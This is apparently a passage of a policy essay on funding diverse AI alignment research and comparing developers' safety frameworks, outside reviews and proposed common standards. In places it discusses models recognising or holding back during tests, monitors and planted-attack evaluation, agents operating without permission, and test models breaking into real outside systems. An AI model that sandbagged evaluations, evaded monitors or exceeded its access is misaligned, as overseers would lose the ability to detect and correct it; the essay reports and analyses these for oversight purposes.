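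The headcount has serious flaws. It puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The headcount also lists only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, while Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, mostly at the big companies. Adding those 500 as a separate category would lower the effective number from 5.0 to 3.9.

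None of these sources shows how much the companies spend on each agenda, in salaries or computing power. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, since a small team with access to thousands of chips can run experiments that a large university group cannot. The evidence suggests that most people in the field do a few kinds of experimental work on current models, and that several quite different agendas would disappear if a handful of people changed jobs.

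### Whether a broader field is a safer one

Commenters on the headcount objected that many people do safety research without calling it that, especially in universities. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked at this wider literature. In November 2023 they found 2,666 papers by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

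The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or damaged images that a model misreads. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an AI agent would accept correction and what happens if it can change its own code.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They argue that presenting it mainly as the prevention of existential risk puts off some researchers and may also lead the public to think the field deals only with extreme scenarios. People who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept. They also point out that the same technical problems come up in current and future systems. For example, a method that stops small changes to an input from causing a model to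 make errors could be useful in both.

The obvious objection is that breadth can dilute work on the worst risks. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on preventing loss of control over AI. If 100 people who study damaged images join, the field grows and may become more varied, but it still has only 20 people working on loss of control. If they all compete for a fixed budget, that number may fall. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own results lend some support to this objection, since the group closest to loss of control was the smallest.

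However, their sample undercounts that group. They acknowledge that it ends in 2023 and leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on loss of control first appears. Newcomers may also bring their own funding and so displace nobody. A funder can welcome a broad field and still measure variety separately for each serious failure. For loss of control, the funder would count only the agendas that could plausibly help prevent it.

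### Why companies neglect expensive methods

An older study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), also found evidence that companies narrow research. It used software to sort AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics. The variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Companies did less research on other methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses in areas such as health.

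The study predates ChatGPT and covers AI research in general, so it doesn't measure today's alignment work. More recent figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggest that something similar may be happening within alignment. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly number of preprints matching its search for safety research rose about elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813. The number matching terms for RLHF and related methods rose about seventyfold, from 25 to 1,777. Some of that growth occurred because researchers coined some of the search terms during those years. But RLHF has also become a standard part of building commercial models, which gives companies a reason to improve it regardless of its effect on safety.

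Klinger and colleagues explain the narrowing partly by the increasing returns that lead to lock-in. They also describe variety as a public good. Whoever keeps an alternative alive bears the whole burden, but others get most of the benefit if the dominant method fails.

Developers may also reject a method with a high safety tax even if it works perfectly and would benefit society. Suppose a method would cost a developer $2 billion a year in lost performance and prevent accidents that do an average of $5 billion a year in harm. Using it would leave society $3 billion a year better off. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the method would save it $1 billion a year and cost it $2 billion. The developer therefore wouldn't use the method and would have little reason to pay for research on it.

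This suggests that public funders should support research that makes such methods cheaper. In the example, the developer would adopt the method without a legal requirement if research brought the cost below $1 billion. A company is unlikely to fund that research by itself if its rivals can use the results for free.

Companies do pay for some outside research. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports, gave more than $5 million to the 11 grantees listed in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content. Research in all four areas is useful, but none of it requires developers to change how they build their models.

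A company can easily withdraw resources it has promised to its own researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Their departures may explain the decision better than the cost of the computing power does, but either could end an agenda that depends on one company.

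### Paying for many small projects

The Alignment Project spread its money widely, among 60 winners with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000 if they received the whole £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute received about 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. It helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

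The institute announced the grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The programme's continuity is already in doubt. The institute promised to open applications for another round that summer, but it no longer expects to run one in 2026. It does plan other academic grant programmes. A researcher who left a popular agenda in the hope of a second grant now has to look elsewhere, which may discourage others from leaving.

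The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, looks for neglected work in a different way. It offers about $5 million a year in four areas, including neurotechnology and the safety of systems with many AI agents. It says that proposals outside the topics listed in those areas face a much higher bar. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) favours projects that can deliver something within one to three years, so the programme adds variety in subject but not in timescale. If many funders apply the same rule, slow research will find no support anywhere, even though each funder's decision was sensible.

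### Betting on one large programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking these guarantees, machine-learning systems that could use the tools, and demonstrations in real settings such as energy grids. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single team for the main phase of the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

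ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA then put its effort into the mathematical tools instead.

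ARIA later also dropped the next round of demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Existing demonstration projects could run to their planned end.

ARIA's programme is a good example of dropping an approach because an assumption behind it turned out to be false. ARIA originally wanted to fund its own specialised AI systems, but it now expects agents built on commercial models to use its tools. This change makes the programme more dependent on the approach everyone else is relying on, since a weakness in those models would affect its work as well. The tools provide some protection because a small, trusted program checks every proof, so an AI agent cannot get a faulty one accepted just by sounding convincing.

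LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has grown much faster. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that it started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), several times the Alignment Project's budget. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and computing infrastructure in Canada.

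The money supports Scientist AI, the goal-free system that Dung and Mai assessed. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a formal argument for its safety. Designers would train the system to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would reward it for hypotheses that explain the evidence well, and never for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have nothing to gain from manipulating anybody. To cause serious harm, it would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers, and the training would penalise the errors that this requires.

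LawZero acknowledges that its argument rests on assumptions that still need experimental tests and covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger systems that act in the world and use the predictor as a component. There is no product yet, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

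Funding this agenda on such a scale makes sense partly because a new kind of model needs expensive computing power, and sixty small grants could not have paid for a test of the idea. Another reason is that LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail that monitors other companies' agents and blocks actions it rates as too dangerous. A developer could add such a guardrail without rebuilding its own model, which should lower the safety tax. However, governments may mistake a single large grant for a varied portfolio. Canada and Germany have made the field more varied by backing an unusual approach, but they should expect that it may fail and decide beforehand which experimental results would justify the later payments.

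### Choosing among proposals

Funders usually choose projects by peer review. For one programme, on protecting infrastructure and social systems, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). This process is good at catching technical errors and weak teams, but less good at finding ideas that divide experts.

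Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10. One gets 7 from everybody, and the other gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The first wins 35 to 32, although two reviewers think the second is the best proposal they have seen.

If the same five people each had their own budget, the second proposal would have two backers. The difference can be very large for unusual ideas. If an idea has an independent 10% chance of convincing each of five experts, it has a 41% chance of convincing at least one but less than a 1% chance of convincing a majority. Manifund, an online funding platform, uses roughly this system of separate budgets. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that its "regrantors" decide independently and can pay within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 from about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000 each.

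The same arithmetic produces the unilateralist's curse, in which one enthusiastic grantmaker is enough to get a dangerous project funded, such as a study that publishes instructions for defeating safeguards. Independent grantmakers therefore need a shared veto over projects that could do serious harm, but not over those that would only waste money.

Funders also have to be independent of one another in practice. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund among its backers. Having several backers protects FAR.AI if one of them withdraws. But if funders generally prefer groups that other funders have already approved, having more funders won't produce more agendas.

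A third way is to put one person in charge, as ARIA does with its programme directors. One person can back an idea that a committee would reject, and can also stop it quickly. The programme then depends heavily on how that person expects AI to develop.

The partial lottery that Wu and O'Connor suggest would suit proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. Reviewers of the Alignment Project's 101 finalists could have funded the best 30, rejected the worst 20 and chosen another 30 by lottery from the remaining 51. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers some years later would show what difference a grant had made, and comparing the winners with the reviewers' top 30 would show how well the rankings predicted results. But a lottery at that stage would do little for unusual ideas, because the first screening had already removed about 700 applications. A funder that wants variety should also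 pick a few proposals by lottery from the plausible ones that fail the first screening.

All these methods can only choose among ideas that somebody has proposed, so the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also looks for more. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes how the funder's grantmakers assess which topics are important, neglected and tractable, then try to persuade researchers to work on them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organization must not lose its willingness to back "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics" as it grows. Because it provides about 70% of the philanthropic money, its view of what is neglected matters more than anyone else's, which is a good reason for it to give part of its budget to people who disagree with it.

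Funders could reasonably combine peer review for large grants, where a weak team could waste a lot of money, with independent grantmakers for small, early ones. They could use a lottery wherever reviewers admit they are guessing.

### When AI does much of the research

AI systems can now carry out whole research projects. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the agency's first trials of systems that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, and use the results to decide what to try next. According to R&D World, the company Autoscience has found it useful to have 100 research agents work independently towards the same goal and then pick the best results.

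Lower research costs make approaches with a small chance of success more worth trying. In Scherer's example, where each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, the most profitable number to run at once was 108. If AI cut the cost to $100 per attempt, that number would rise to about 340, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 66% to 97%. Two people with a large computing budget might also be able to pursue an agenda that once needed a team of engineers, which weakens the argument that a small field has to concentrate its efforts.

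These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and copies of one model are not. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being able to think of the right approach at all. If it can, each run has a 10% chance of success, so a single run succeeds 1% of the time overall. The chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds depends mainly on how many different models do the work:

| How the 100 runs are divided | Chance of at least one success |
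|---|---|
| One model, 100 runs | 10% |
| Two models, 50 runs each | 19% |
| Five models, 20 runs each | 37% |
| Ten models, 10 runs each | 49% |
| 100 independent attempts | 63% |

With one model, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few dozen runs, and later runs mostly search the same places again. The other rows are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that different models' errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make increasingly similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

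There is also evidence that safety training makes models' outputs more alike. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites studies in which models express a narrower range of ideas after alignment training and do worse at open-ended creative tasks. Changing the settings that control randomness does not restore the lost variety and tends to add incoherence faster than novelty. In the paper's own experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who was usually a woman in a relationship with a man unless the opening indicated otherwise. Even when a story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse female.

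Stories about nurses are very different from alignment research, and the model is old and small. A direct test would give several models the same open safety problem, sort their proposals by the assumptions they rely on, and compare the effective number of groups with that for human researchers' proposals. The test would be cheap, and funders should want the result before they pay for large-scale automated research.

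When AI makes it easy to explore many alignment methods, checking them becomes the bottleneck. A thousand proposed methods are of little use if nobody can tell which of them work. If AI does the checking as well, a model that reviews work by its own copies may miss exactly what they missed. Formal proof is the best protection where it is possible, because ARIA's proof checker does not depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the proof. But a proof only shows that a system meets its specification, and if the same model also wrote the specification, it may have left out the same danger it overlooked in its other work.

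Funders could therefore ask grantees to report which models generated the ideas, ran the experiments and checked the results. Five equally funded agendas count as five if they fail independently. If one model does most of the work on all of them, and every pair has an overlap of 0.5 as a result, they count as about 1.7 independent agendas. Using a different developer's model to check the results would help somewhat. It would probably help more to have some of the research led by people who start from assumptions that the models rarely propose.

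## Letting laboratories differ above a common minimum

A developer that relies on a bad safety practice can harm people who had no say in it, so there is less reason to let developers choose their own practices than to let researchers choose theirs. How much freedom developers should still have depends partly on how much their practices really differ and whether anyone learns from the differences.

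### One template, filled in differently

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In each, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them.

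METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, compared the policies of 12 developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all 12 as covering who is accountable and how the policy can change. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do during a test. Nine covered how often to test. Cohere and xAI were missing from all three of those lists. (The comparison appears to predate the newest policies, so some of these gaps may have closed.)

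The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
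| Trigger for action | The company judges that a model has crossed a threshold | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Main safeguards | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, hired attackers, protection of the weights | Protections before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | Limits on use, and graded security levels for the weights |
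| Who can accept the remaining risk | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Google's own internal bodies |

The two frameworks' coverage differs most clearly on cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of test results. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the same ability alone would not have triggered anything in it. Anthropic handles some dangers through other policies, so the omission doesn't mean that it ignores hacking. But a reader comparing the two frameworks could not tell which company would act first.

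In April 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and left it to the company's terms of service (Fortune, 2025). Google added manipulation to its main framework that September (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI brought it back in May 2026, but in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

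The frameworks also differ in what counts as evidence. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anthropic has instead given up fixed lists of tests and controls for future models, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anyone can check xAI's numbers, but a limit of one lie in two rules out very little. An argument can draw on far more evidence, but someone has to judge it, and at all these companies that is normally the company itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes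 OpenAI for not specifying how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, which makes the framework a weaker commitment than it looks.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it split that promise into two lists. The first covers what it expects to do regardless of others. The second is more demanding and covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, but Anthropic will not commit to following it alone. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that rivals would create anyway, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board.

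Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about this is better than having a commitment the company would break, though the effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how its rivals respond.

Both companies' safeguards now depend partly on what other developers do. One reckless release could give several developers a reason to relax their safeguards in the same month, causing separate protections to fail together.

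Anthropic's policy also commits it to stronger precautions in some cases, depending on where its rivals stand. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its serious rivals can make that argument, it will match them or wait. And if a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. All three promises require evidence about what goes on inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough.

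### Whether anyone learns from the differences

Suppose one developer reports 4 cases in which its models tried to get round a restriction, and another reports 40. If the first checks a tenth of its models' work and the second checks all of it, the true rates may be identical. Unless developers use the same definition of a case and report how much work they checked, differences between their counts mostly reflect how thoroughly they looked.

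Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks the field is some way from fixing this. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the model to do well on them. Cotra worries that plans to "audit" and "verify" safety are moving faster than the science.

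The one good opportunity to compare companies from the inside came in February and March 2026, when METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids inviting comparisons between the four and calls for clearer standards of disclosure. Avoiding comparisons was probably sensible in a voluntary pilot, since a company that expects to come last can decline to take part. But it meant that outsiders did not learn whose practice works best.

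Published policies are a poor basis for comparing companies, because companies do not always follow them. Anthropic's policy on biological weapons relies heavily on classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. A company with the same lapse but no duty to report it would have looked better.

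Incident reports could be the quickest way for developers to learn from each other. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and a report about Google's Gemini in The Indian Express describe the same kind of accident at two other developers, each with its own framework. The first developer to notice could have warned the others to check their test environments that day.

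### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Outside review is the other way to find out whether a practice works, and the best public example so far is METR's review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report runs to 186 pages and covers Anthropic's models as of July 2026. Its part on misalignment builds an argument from eight claims. In outline, Anthropic argues that:

- its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed;
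- the misalignment it knows about would be expected to do little harm;
- severe misalignment that it has failed to notice, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely;
- monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

Anthropic is surer of some of these claims than others, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its barriers would stop a model with pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is the model family being assessed.

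Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public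 evidence suggested.

It makes sense here to agree with the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A model can hide a skill but can't fake one it lacks, so repeated failure at hard tasks is fairly good evidence. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about a model's aims, because a misaligned model that recognised the test would also behave well. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own argument.

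The difference matters because capability limits don't last. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a model has the skills for serious sabotage, a 10% chance that such a model would attempt it, and a 50% chance that the barriers would fail. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model has an 80% chance of having the skills, the risk rises fortyfold to 4%, even if the other two probabilities stay the same and no safeguard is weakened. Anthropic's policy allows a developer to rely on capability limits at first and calls for stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this stronger evidence is not ready. The review also appeared in October, about three months after the date it covered, and the next model may be released before the next review is published.

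Two METR reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research support the worry. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

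By then METR had much better access. According to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. The access improved METR's conclusions more than it improved what other people could learn from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and it will come up again, because the details that show whether a safeguard works often also show how to build a better model.

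Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that it has only the authority Anthropic chooses to grant. The last point is the hardest to answer. METR did publish criticism that Anthropic could have blocked, which counts in favour of both, but a check that depends on the goodwill of the company under review may disappear when it is most needed.

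### The case for one practice

The economic argument is that competition rewards whoever has the cheapest safeguards. Take two developers that share a market worth $1 billion a year in profit. Good safeguards cost each of them $100 million. A developer that drops them also becomes faster and takes $200 million of business from a rival that keeps them, but each careless developer causes accidents that cost both companies $75 million on average. The table gives one developer's yearly profit in millions of dollars:

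| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 400 | 125 |
| Drop safeguards | 625 | 350 |

Each company earns more by dropping the safeguards, whatever its rival does. But if both drop them, each earns 350 instead of the 400 it would earn if both kept them, so both would gain from a rule that required both to keep them. Where one careless developer can cause a disaster, outsiders need such a rule even more than the companies do.

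Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks competition can also improve safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice. The spread of safety frameworks from one company to twelve partly supports this. But a document is easier to copy than an expensive safeguard, and recruits can only reward practices they can see. Amodei also accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real".

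### The case against

The problem with a common practice is that the people writing it would get a good deal wrong, judging by Anthropic's record. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and some of the changes correct plain mistakes. The first version called for thorough tests every three months, which pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also called for a safety margin, to show that a model would stay below a danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its techniques could not support such predictions with confidence. If lawmakers had applied those rules to every laboratory in 2023, the whole industry would have run the same rushed tests.

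A drawback of letting companies revise their policies is that a company may move a threshold when it gets close. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research several times. Under the July 2026 version, a model doesn't cross the threshold just by making progress much faster than it would have been without AI, as long as the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. That may well be right, but the change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date to which METR's November review applies. An outsider can't tell from the text alone whether the company had understood the danger better or found the old threshold inconvenient.

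A deeper problem with the shared template is that every framework depends on tests to reveal a dangerous ability or tendency in time. Anthropic's method does differ in requiring an argument, but that argument draws on the same sort of tests. If models learn to recognise tests or hold back during them, all the companies could miss the danger, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the models were safe. Making the template compulsory would discourage anyone from trying another approach.

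Incumbents would also have a large part in writing any standard, since they have the experts. In the profit example, if accidents harmed only other people, each developer would earn 500 without safeguards, and neither would want the rule. An industry body is therefore likely to be strict about dangers that hurt the industry and relaxed about those that fall on everyone else. It may also favour requirements that only large firms can afford. A $50 million testing programme is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 50% for one with $100 million. Anthropic reasonably recommends sparing small developers unnecessary burdens, but a small company can still have a very dangerous model, so it would be better to tie the duties to what the model can do.

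### Attempts to act together in 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who pay for it and can be fined or expelled. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A similar body for AI could hire people who understand the technology and change a rule faster than a legislature can. But it would have the weakness just described, because its members would fund it and supply most of its expertise. Whether it worked would depend on how independent and well informed the supervising agency was.

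So far the companies have agreed only to something looser. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei adds that it recommends steps similar to the access that Anthropic has given METR. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it less favourably, saying that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, the accord does little more than give critics something to quote when a company falls short.

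Anthropic then acted alone. In the second part of his essay, at the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company is also pausing the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up.

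Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay may still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to fix its monitoring, but a delay by one company does almost nothing to slow the whole field. The obvious next step would be for several companies to delay together.

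American competition law makes that difficult, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's current name), claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to show there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are fairly weak evidence of one.

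Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about any meeting with a rival. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right for most of what a common minimum needs, because sharing incident reports, definitions and test methods restricts nobody's output, and guidance could confirm that it is legal. A joint pause in training, however, is meant to restrict output. Companies that want one would do better to ask for a law that requires it of all developers, including those who would never have joined a voluntary pact.

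### A minimum for everyone, and room above it

The evidence from these companies suggests that the minimum should mostly concern what developers disclose and who can check it. Every frontier developer should have to:

1. Assess the same short list of severe risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish its reasons if it thinks one doesn't apply.
2. State beforehand which results would make it delay or stop, and who may decide otherwise. Each exception should be public, and one that relies on a rival's behaviour should need approval from someone outside management.
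3. Report serious incidents and lapses in its safeguards within days, using shared definitions, to a body that can warn other developers.
4. Admit outside reviewers who can see the unredacted evidence and publish their conclusions without the company's consent. Someone other than the company should choose them and guarantee their funding.
5. Protect the weights of its most dangerous models to a common standard, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

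The first four would cost little compared with training a model, and they don't commit anyone to a theory of alignment. The fifth does require a particular kind of safeguard, which is justified because one failure there can be permanent. Redactions will remain a problem. Letting reviewers from several organisations see the evidence in confidence would partly solve this, since more than one group would then judge it.

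Above the minimum, developers should be free to choose their training methods, monitors, and test designs, and whether to set numerical limits or write arguments. Experts disagree about these choices, and a second method may catch what the first one misses.

Developers will also use that freedom to save money, so somebody has to tell an honest alternative from a weak one. Cost is a useful first clue, and a company that replaces an expensive safeguard with a cheap one should have to bring better evidence than a company that does the reverse. It also helps to check whether the company has named a result that would make it give the method up, and whether it would be content for the rival it trusts least to rely on the same method.

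The best evidence about an alternative method comes from running it and the usual method on the same planted attacks. Suppose the minimum is to catch 90 out of 100, and the usual monitor catches 95. Two developers each propose a replacement that catches 93. The first catches four of the five attacks that the usual monitor missed, while the second catches none of them. With only 100 attacks, neither is clearly worse than the usual monitor. But adding the first to the usual monitor would raise the total to 99, if the result held up on a fresh set of attacks, while adding the second would leave it at 95. A regulator could allow both, since both meet the minimum. But other developers have reason to copy only the first, and they will learn this only if its developer has to publish which attacks it caught.

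## What bank regulation shows about uniform rules

If a minimum safety standard for AI developers contains a mistake, every developer that complies will repeat it. The world's large banks have had a common minimum standard for capital since 1988, and economists and lawyers still argue about whether it made the 2008 financial crisis worse.

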